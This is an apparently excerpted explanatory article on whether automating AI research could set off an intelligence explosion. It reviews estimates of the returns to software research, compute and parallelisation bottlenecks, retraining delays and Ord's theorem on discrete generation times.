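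A better answer is that a loop does not require each machine to become cleverer, because twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. The number of researchers can then grow in proportion to computing power, however slowly intelligence grows. But twice as many identical researchers might not make discoveries twice as fast, because they might have the same ideas or have to wait for the chips that run the experiments.

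### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objected that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, whereas the thesis has to hold through many rounds of improvement. A sceptic can accept that returns were high in 1940 and still expect them to fall later.

He also accused Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent the computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis entirely in terms of design ability, but the example still wouldn't support it. Turing's machines had no obvious design ability, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is hard to call small, since Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person couldn't have.

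Both objections succeed against the Turing example, but they don't show that the thesis is false, or that it would fail before machines far surpassed people. Observations of many successive AI systems would be much better evidence for or against the thesis than the Turing example is.

Thorstad examined every detailed suggestion in the chapter of *Superintelligence* where Bostrom argued that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might stay low. He found some plausible but too weak. For instance, programmers could quickly simplify the first emulation of a human brain, but Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns afterwards. An AI could read the entire Library of Congress, but humanity as a whole already has that knowledge and hasn't become superintelligent. He thought other suggestions, such as that only a single software insight might be missing, merely restated the hope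 that an intelligence explosion would happen.

The most important dispute was over whether research effort had stayed constant as computing capacity grew. Bostrom had supposed that capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If so, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) fell as fast as capacity rose, and the capacity of a system that improved itself would grow to infinity. Thorstad answered that effort had risen 18-fold. He concluded that hardware had become harder to improve, and intelligence much harder.

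Thorstad's correction is right about the effort but changes less than he suggested. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of capacity, whereas the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed for one more doubling. The last doubling before 2014 added at least a million times as many transistors as the first one after 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 50,000. Bostrom assumed a faster fall, but his equation would still produce an explosion if research effort rose in step with capacity. Thorstad's conclusion depends on his other claim, that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

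### A property of the whole economy

A more sweeping objection is that the argument for an explosion focuses too much on individual minds. The writer Magnus Vinding distinguishes between intelligence as an individual's mental abilities and intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the moon takes both, but no mind could do it without steelworks, rocket fuel, radio and thousands of other tools, many of which people made with earlier tools.

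In Vinding's view, the whole network of people and machines has been recursively improving itself for centuries. Human brains have grown little if at all in the past 20,000 years, yet people can now do far more. A machine with better mental abilities would therefore improve only one part of the network, and the other parts would soon limit further progress. Vinding expects growth to continue at roughly the familiar pace as machines overtake people at one task after another.

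Vinding's historical evidence is that computers have been better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades without a growth explosion. World economic growth averaged more than 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s, even though computers did a growing share of scientific work. His *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021) added that the performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had fallen behind its earlier trend since the early 2010s. Some technologies also have little room left to improve. Electric motors already turn about 90% of their energy into motion, so their efficiency can never double.

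He addressed the obvious counterexample, the exponential growth between 2012 and 2018 in the computing power that companies used to train their largest AI models. He thought this growth had ended in 2018, and pointed out that the AI company DeepMind had lost more than a billion dollars in three years. That was a bad forecast, as companies have since used vastly more computing power for training and spent far more than DeepMind lost.

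He had a better point that a model by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, fitted recent history worse and worse. The model used the long-run historical trend to predict far higher economic growth. Actual growth was nearly always towards the top of the model's predicted range between 1600 and 1970, but always towards the bottom from 1980 to 2019.

Slow growth since the arrival of computers is weaker evidence against a singularity than it looks. In the ten-step example, speeding up arithmetic a billion times does little while people still have to do the other steps, so growth could stay ordinary through nine steps of automation and change only at the tenth. Vinding replies that limits would remain after the tenth step, because smarter software can't do much about chip factories and power stations that depend on other equipment.

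That reply works best against an explosion in the whole economy. It works less well against a software-only loop, where the product is an algorithm and the main tools are chips the company already owns. Years of AI progress could then arrive in months while the economy grew as usual. The resulting AI would face Vinding's bottlenecks afterwards, with far more researchers to work on them, which might or might not help. More researchers can't shorten essential physical processes, such as the growth of a crop or the running of a clinical trial.

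### Why the answer depends on measurement

By 2024, defenders and sceptics of a singularity no longer disagreed much about the form of the problem. Thorstad noted that several models favourable to a singularity already include diminishing returns. Defenders accept that new ideas get harder to find, and sceptics can accept that the number of researchers might grow. Aghion and his co-authors showed that the same equations give an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on how much of the work machines can do and on φ, the effect of existing knowledge on research productivity.

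Small differences in these numbers have large effects. Suppose that machines do all the research and that their number rises in step with *A*. After ten doublings of *A*, the next doubling takes a quarter as long as the first if φ is 0.2, and four times as long if φ is −0.2. We can't determine which value is closer to the truth from comparisons with fishing or stories about Turing.

The chip industry's records can be used to measure diminishing returns because they cover both research effort and the resulting progress. But the results can't simply be applied to AI software, where researchers may have more left to discover or almost nothing. Modern AI software also has a much shorter record, since its current methods became dominant only after 2012, and companies keep most details of their research spending private.

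## Can software improve itself fast enough? Estimates from 2025

The chip industry's records cover four decades of research by people in one field. In 2025 several researchers tried to measure the returns to research in AI software, to find out whether a software-only loop would speed up once AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Most of their central estimates of *r* were above 1, the threshold above which the loop accelerates. But those estimates used data from years when companies were buying more and more chips, and a rough correction for a fixed stock puts them below 1.

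### Deriving *r*

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from a version of Jones's equation in which *A* is software quality and *E* is the effective amount of research labour:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the work gets harder and equals 1 − φ in Jones's notation.

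Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Once AI systems do all the research, *E* rises in step with *A*, so:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

The weakest step is the assumption that *E* is proportional to *A*. This is true by definition if *A* measures how cheaply a company can run an AI researcher of a given ability. But existing estimates of *r* for AI are based on how cheaply a company can train one, and cheaper training mostly gives a company more capable systems rather than more of them. The step then holds only if a model with twice the effective training compute is worth twice as many researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. The true *r* could be higher than the estimates if one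 brilliant researcher achieves more than any number of mediocre ones, or lower if intelligence grows much more slowly than effective compute.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the returns to efficiency and capability improvements separately and concludes that a software-only loop runs away only if both are above 1. METR (2026) considers the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

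The loop would also start with a large jump in labour, which is separate from *r*. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They say this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

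That last assumption may be wrong. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) points out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The jump sets the loop's starting speed, and *r* determines whether it speeds up after that.

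### Three fields and one company

Researchers can estimate *r* before any loop exists, because the same equation describes research by people. If software improves at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the growth-rate formula must be growing equally fast. It follows that:

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research input

Eth and Davidson also made a crude estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4. They advised readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate. Most programmers don't design algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of research effort.

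In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made more careful estimates for three fields of AI: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. For each field, they took an existing estimate of how fast software was becoming more efficient, and measured research input by counting the field's papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific publications.

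The central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, so the method gave about a 5% chance that *r* was below 1.07. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Taken at face value, these estimates make a runaway loop quite likely, but they rest on limited data.

A count of language papers leaves out work borrowed from other fields. Most language models, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that technique owes a great deal to computer vision. The measure of progress is weaker still, since Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each field and had to assume that progress was steady. A single average would hide any speed-up after 2024 from systems that reason step by step.

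The separate values of λ and β are also hard to believe. Across the three fields λ averages 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In practice, doubling the number of researchers usually makes progress less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill accept that an exponent above 1 is unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right even if neither number is.

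Another estimate doesn't rely on papers and instead uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, and *r* comes to about 0.96. This method ignores what OpenAI learned from outside researchers. University research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth rate of research input and raise *r*.

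### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues estimated how fast a loop might go from the averages for the three fields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone takes to double training efficiency.

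| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Software quality compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Most of the speedup comes late, though, so the nine doublings in that time happen only a little over twice as fast as they would without acceleration, when they would take about three years and five months. Less than two months later, the equation gives infinite quality, so it must have stopped describing real research by then.

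The values of λ and β affect the calculated time much more than they affect whether the loop accelerates. If both were half as large, which would make λ a more believable 0.70, *r* would be unchanged and the loop would still run away. But the difference between λ and β would also halve, so the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. Two people who agree exactly about *r* could therefore disagree by more than a year about when a singularity would become obvious.

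The example also starts at the present pace, although millions of automated researchers would probably shorten the first doubling. It ignores compute, data and training time, all of which could lengthen every doubling. Jones's equation has only described inputs and outputs that grew by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that it implies almost instant progress for a company with enough researchers, although researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

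### When *r* is below 1

A loop with *r* below 1 keeps improving the software, but more and more slowly. Eth and Davidson worked through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the software becomes about 32 times as good in 300 days.

At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the same progress would take almost two years. By the second year the loop would have lost most of its speed, and the software would improve only about fourfold that year, compared with more than sixfold at the steady pace. Eth and Davidson thought the first year might be roughly as fast as total AI progress today, including gains from buying more and better chips, which is a large effect for a loop that dies out but well short of a singularity.

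The outcome in this case depends on the initial jump. If the first doubling still took 4.5 months after automation, the second would take about six months and the third about eight. Progress would then be slower than before automation, because companies today keep up their pace by hiring more people and buying more chips each year, which the example rules out.

An *r* of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence unless people aimed for it. Eth and Davidson suggested that people might produce something close to it by restricting research whenever progress seemed too fast and relaxing the rules whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

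### Do experiments need ever more compute?

A company with a million AI researchers and no more chips than before might leave many of them waiting for experiments to finish.

Ho and Whitfill made the simplest correction for this, weighting compute by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59%. A broader count of research costs raised the share to about 75%, and they chose two-thirds, which lies between the two. With that weight, doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed raises research input by only 26%. *r* falls to a third of its former value, so the highest central estimate drops from 1.9 to about 0.6. Even the upper end of the interval for language models drops from 3.21 to about 1.07.

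The size of the correction depends on how well extra thought can replace extra chips. Researchers might get by with fewer experiments by choosing them better, catching mistakes before they start and stopping failures early. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Here it is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that it changes the condition for an explosion:

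- Above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that the loop runs away if λ is larger than β, as before.
- At exactly 1, the loop has to pass Ho and Whitfill's stricter test.
- Below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. Growth can then accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

They thought the last condition implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

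To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and all four companies used more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu compared the two trends once using the compute available for research, and once using the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, since an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one.

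| Data | Elasticity, measuring compute directly | Elasticity, counting experiments at the largest scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different estimate of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first method suggests that labour replaces compute easily, and the second that it can't replace compute at all. The second method's estimate of −0.10 is outside the range the model allows, since an elasticity can't be negative, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell, while the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages as each generation of models needed far more compute.

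Neither result is strong. The two researchers took the split between research and training compute from one company in one year, when OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training, and applied it to every company in every year. The second method therefore assumes that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, which is close to assuming part of the answer. The first method has better data, but its result fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters most for an explosion.

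In a further reply to the worry about chips, Eth and Davidson argued that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If anyone could train a system the size of GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020) on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. If the number of useful experiments rises in step with software quality, as the number of AI researchers does, then chips are no longer a special obstacle and the condition is again that λ is larger than β.

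Whitfill and Wu objected to this reply because more efficient software not only reduces the compute each experiment needs but also makes the largest models more capable, so the number of experiments a company can run at the new largest scale stays the same. The two pairs therefore disagree about whether ideas need testing at that scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much compute, which is good evidence that small experiments are often enough. But working at a thousandth of the scale helps only once. To keep the loop accelerating, researchers would have to draw conclusions from experiments that were smaller and smaller relative to the largest model.

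Ho and Whitfill wanted companies or researchers to settle such questions by experiment, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discovered. But only a few companies have enough chips to check whether a discovery works at full scale.

### A ceiling can still be high

An elasticity below 1 rules out unlimited acceleration but still allows a large speed-up. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, giving compute and labour equal weight.

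| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited labour can speed up progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | No speed-up |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

As the value rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the ceiling on improvement goes from modest to enormous. Whitfill and Wu's data can't show whether the true value is between those numbers, or where in the range it falls.

With a ceiling of 32, progress also wouldn't stay 32 times as fast for long, because the work keeps getting harder while research effort can't rise any further. Suppose λ and β are both 1, software currently doubles every 4.5 months, and a company reaches the ceiling on the first day. The first doubling takes about six days. After about six months the software is 32 times as good, which would have taken almost two years at the old pace. By then the growth rate is back where it started, and it keeps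 falling.

### Which way the estimates are wrong

Existing estimates of *r* are probably too high for a software-only loop because they come from a period when software and compute improved together. Attributing all the efficiency gains of that period to researchers includes gains that only the extra chips made possible. The transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, is large in big training runs but small in little ones. Each increase in scale also opened up new problems, and researchers could solve the easy ones first. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep searching for improvements at a scale others had already explored.

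Most estimates of *r* also have a bias in the other direction, because they measure only the compute needed for the main training run and leave out post-training. Post-training is the work companies do on a model after that run, including further training on particular skills, better instructions and software that lets the model use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that single post-training techniques often improved performance in their particular areas as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. These gains multiply the gains from better training, so counting them raises the estimated growth rate of software and hence *r*.

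Eth and Davidson put rough numbers on both biases. They thought post-training and similar gains might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. That gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgments, and each is about large enough to decide whether the loop dies out or accelerates. The final range fairly supports their conclusion that an explosion was "at least decently likely" on fixed hardware, but would also support calling it about as likely as not.

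Data may be another limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that software progress partly consists of getting the same ability from less data, so a self-improvement loop doesn't need a growing supply. Better data is harder to get. Companies now pay human experts for examples and build practice tasks from software that people have written, but neither method helps much once a system is better than the experts. AI would then have to produce better data itself, which it can do when it can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming. The loop would probably slow down where checking takes months of laboratory work.

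### The time it takes to train a model

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson found that retraining delays the acceleration of software progress but does not prevent it. Training a leading model takes about three months, which seems to limit AI to four rounds of self-improvement a year if every improvement has to wait for a new training run.

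He estimated that software must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also halve the training time, which it can do by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of the whole cycle then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, which is about 20% slower.

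An extra doubling of software causes a proportionally larger delay when the loop is faster. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software. One extra doubling makes that 3.6, so the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The argument also works only if a company can spread a training run over more and more chips at once, since the company shortens the run by using all its chips for less time.

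Davidson got much longer delays from a second model, in which AI takes over research suddenly and training runs haven't had time to become shorter. The table gives the months until the model's equations reach infinity, for a first training run of 30 or 100 days.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
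| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months was unlikely unless training runs had already become shorter or companies could make large gains without retraining. Such gains could come from post-training or from running existing models more efficiently. He described the work as a rough research note, and its results depend heavily on how suddenly automation arrives. Ord later added generation time to the equations for an explosion in a more general way.

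### How far the loop could run

No loop can keep *r* above 1 forever, because at the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, extra research achieves nothing and *r* is zero. A singularity depends on how much the software can improve before *r* falls below 1. In the 17-month example, the software has to become about 370 times as good for progress to become ten times as fast, and about 130,000 times as good for progress to become a hundred times as fast.

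Eth and Davidson saw no good reason to think the limit lies just above the first systems able to automate AI research. Those systems will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, so a more efficient way of learning must exist. Chalmers used the same kind of argument against a ceiling on intelligence near the human level. The efficiency argument isn't conclusive, because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with. Some of the gap may also come from differences between brains and chips that no software can remove.

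They also noted that the earlier AI takes over the research, the more likely *r* is to be above 1 at the time, because researchers will have used up fewer of the easier improvements. A long delay before full automation would therefore make an explosion on fixed chips less likely as well as later.

*r* would probably fall gradually, so a single estimate of its present value is less useful than it looks. If the gap between λ and β started at 0.39, as in the 17-month example, and shrank evenly to zero over ten doublings of software quality, progress would peak at about four times its starting speed and then slow down. If the gap had stayed at 0.39, progress would have been about 15 times as fast by that point. In both cases, *r* would stay above 1 for all ten doublings. A fourfold speed-up would still matter a great deal if millions of automated researchers had already made the starting speed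 ten times today's.

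## What the equations of 2026 show

The 2025 debate about *r* concerned a fixed stock of chips. In practice, AI companies buy more chips every year, engineers keep improving the chips, and AI increasingly helps with the engineering. In 2026, economists published models that include these factors, which makes explosive growth look easier to reach. Other 2026 models include the time each round of improvement takes and the difficulty of dividing research among more and more workers, which makes it look harder.

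### Loops that strengthen one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors, such as software and chips, whose discoveries help one another. Better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, so more of them can work on chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers to work on software. The paper also includes an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth is explosive, meaning super-exponential, if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

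Two loops that would each fizzle out can keep each other going. The numbers in this table are invented to show how.

| | Change in the flow of new software improvements | Change in the flow of new chip improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Software gets 10% better | +6% | +4% |
| Chips get 10% better | +5% | +7% |
| Both get 10% better | about +11% | about +11% |

If only software improves, making it 10% better increases its yearly improvement by 6%, so its percentage growth rate falls. The same happens if only chips improve. When both improve together, yearly improvements grow faster than the level of either technology, and growth accelerates. For a larger set of sectors, Davidson and colleagues put these effects into a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole set of feedback loops amplifies itself. Growth is explosive if the eigenvalue is above 1, and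 in the example it is 1.1.

The condition for explosive growth across the whole economy is that each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that this depends on labour's share of income, how strongly returns diminish in each field of research, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Using past estimates of diminishing returns, they calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, while automating 8% would only double the long-run growth rate.

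Automation is unlikely to be so even across sectors, and the simulation concentrates it in software. When AI does all the software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

### What the six-year result depends on

The most important assumption is about how much the tasks people still do limit output. Davidson and colleagues use the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, in which doubling one kind of work always raises output by the same proportion, however scarce the other kinds are. Suppose machines take over tasks that make up 13% of costs and then do a million times as much of them. Under this formula, output rises about sixfold, and another millionfold increase raises it sixfold again. If the other tasks limited the whole process, as in the ten-step research project described earlier, output would rise by at most 15%, and the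 second millionfold increase would add almost nothing.

Farming's shrinking share of income is evidence against the formula, because under Cobb–Douglas a sector keeps the same share of spending however cheap its product becomes. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important. In a version of the model that includes them, they found that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The result could therefore fail if AI took over 5% of the tasks outside software and then took over few more.

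In the model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods, because diminishing returns have been much milder in hardware than elsewhere. By the earlier calculation from the Moore's law record, each doubling of chip density took only about 14% more research than the last. If chips become much harder to improve near their physical limits, the model overstates this effect.

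The timing is the least certain part. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity in the equations, and that the six-year calibration leaves out bottlenecks. They call their analysis "a statement about possibility". The simulation is better evidence that explosive growth doesn't require automating most of the economy than that it would take six years.

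### Chips and robot factories

Hardware can extend a software loop in two ways. AI can improve chip technology by designing better chips for existing production lines or by developing new ways to manufacture chips. AI can also increase chip production by directing robots that build more factories.

An essay by Forethought put the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%. It gave about 65% for chip technology and about 80% for chip production. These figures are judgments based on mathematics that Halperin and Houlden had not yet published.

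The production loop gets the best odds because copying a factory takes no new ideas. Suppose robots could build everything they needed to reproduce themselves, including mines, power stations and chip factories, in a year. Their number would double every year even if technology stood still, and any research that made them quicker to build would shorten the doubling time. A software loop can't keep growing this way without new ideas, because an AI company gains nothing from inventing the same algorithm twice.

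Robots can't yet do this, and as long as people had to do some of the construction, they would limit its speed. The hardware loops are the most likely to sustain acceleration, but they are also the slowest. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, while developers can improve their training methods in months. The hardware loops therefore add a good deal to the chance that a singularity ever happens, but much less to the chance that one happens before 2030.

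### Improvement in steps

Models like Davidson's treat improvement as continuous, so each gain starts to help with the next one immediately. Most of them use or lead to an equation of this form, where *A* is the AI's ability or efficiency and *k* is a constant:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

If the exponent is above 1, *A* becomes infinite at a fixed date, and the same is true of all super-exponential growth in equations of this type. Ord's main point is that real feedback loops work in discrete steps. A company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one.

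When the exponent is 2 and *A* and *k* both start at 1, *A* becomes infinite after one unit of time in the continuous equation. If the AI instead improves in steps, and each step adds the square of the current level, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but *A* is finite after every step, so it never becomes infinite if each step takes the same time.

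The steps don't all have to take the same time, however. Ord proves that *A* becomes infinite by a fixed date if, and only if, two things are true:

- The generation time (the length of each cycle) shrinks so fast that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.
- The gains from all those cycles add up to more than any limit.

Exceeding one condition can't make up for falling short of the other. Ord gives an extreme example on each side, and putting numbers on them shows that the theorem has little to do with how dramatic the growth is.

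In the first example, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. If *A* starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four cycles, or just over two years. But *A* never becomes infinite, because the cycles shorten too slowly for their total length, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, to stay finite.

In the second example, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/*n* to *A*. All the cycles together take about 100.6 years, and *A* is infinite at the end. *A* has risen by only about 70 after half of that time, and by about 461 a year before the end. By the halfway point each cycle would have to take about 10⁻²³ seconds, which is too short for any computer.

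Only the second example has a mathematical singularity, while only the first would feel like one to anybody living through it. (The first would break down almost as soon, since no measure of ability could keep growing like that.)

### A floor on the generation time

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some cycles take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that lets it use tools. But that software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out unless the model itself also improved.

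As with Solomonoff's series, a shortest possible cycle rules out a vertical asymptote but not a very steep rise. If each cycle makes an AI 20% better, yearly cycles improve it by 20% a year, monthly cycles make it about nine times as good in a year, and weekly cycles make it about 13,000 times as good. The same argument applies to the six-year simulation, in which only 24 three-month training runs fit one after another. If each run doubled the quality of the software, it would be about 17 million times as good at the end, which is finite but enough for a singularity in the sense used here.

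Ord expects an explosion with a minimum generation time to pass through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers, then super-exponential as AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. It finally levels off as the AI approaches some limit. That limit might be well below the highest intelligence physically possible, for instance if developers were still using the same kind of chip or neural network.

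In an interview recorded in July 2026, however, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. This judgment goes further than the theorem, which doesn't rule out a fast, finite explosion.

An infinite value can also result from the choice of scale, as it did on one of Hutter's two scales for chess programs. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, could become infinite for an AI that is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested but still lacks important abilities, such as creativity or learning from a few examples.

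### Two quantities called *r*

Ord defines *r* differently from the 2025 estimates. Ho and Whitfill's *r* is the ratio λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how fast the work gets harder. Ord's *r* is the exponent in the equation above, which equals 1 + λ − β when AI does all the research. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether the loop accelerates.

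The two versions of *r* can differ on how fast progress accelerates. With the averages that Chan and colleagues used, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, both are about 1.39, so they are easy to confuse. If λ and β are both halved, the ratio λ/β is still 1.39 but the exponent falls to about 1.2. Only the exponent reflects the slower acceleration, which lengthened the time to a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to 32 in the earlier example.

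Ord also points out that equations of this kind describe AI labour becoming cheaper and more plentiful while the intelligence of each AI stays the same. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But greater intelligence couldn't entirely replace cheaper labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likens efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. In that model, if AI became smarter without becoming cheaper to run, the number of automated researchers would stay fixed and growth would fade.

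### Work that can't be divided

Even a fast-growing population of AI researchers might not produce ever faster research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), who heads economics research at Epoch AI, starts from the fact that a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful parts of a problem at the same time and combine the results. Trammell argues that only a limited number of researchers can do this at any moment.

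His example is a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements and then build on the results. The standard models allow for waste when more researchers work at once, but they still assume that a company with enough researchers could advance as fast as it liked.

Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, which is anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once. One example would be a simulator that let engineers test many changes to the factory at the same time, and another is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the parallelization technology.

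Chan and colleagues' figures can illustrate the consequences. Suppose that the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software quality doubles:

| Growth in the number of *usefully employed* researchers with each doubling of software quality | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 76% | Acceleration, as in the standard model |
| 1.8 times | 88% | Slower acceleration |
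| 1.65 times | 100% | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.4 times | 126% | Slowdown |

The first three rows are cases Trammell describes, and the fourth follows from the same arithmetic. The company has the same number of researchers in every row, and only the number who have something useful to do changes. Nobody knows which row is realistic, since economists have barely studied the question. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past, so past data contain little information about the other limit.

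He sees two reasons why AI research can't be split up indefinitely. First, experiments contain long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten the chains. These chains are also one reason to expect a lower limit on Ord's generation time. Second, a million AI researchers have to coordinate, which requires a million different things to try and a way to learn from one another's results.

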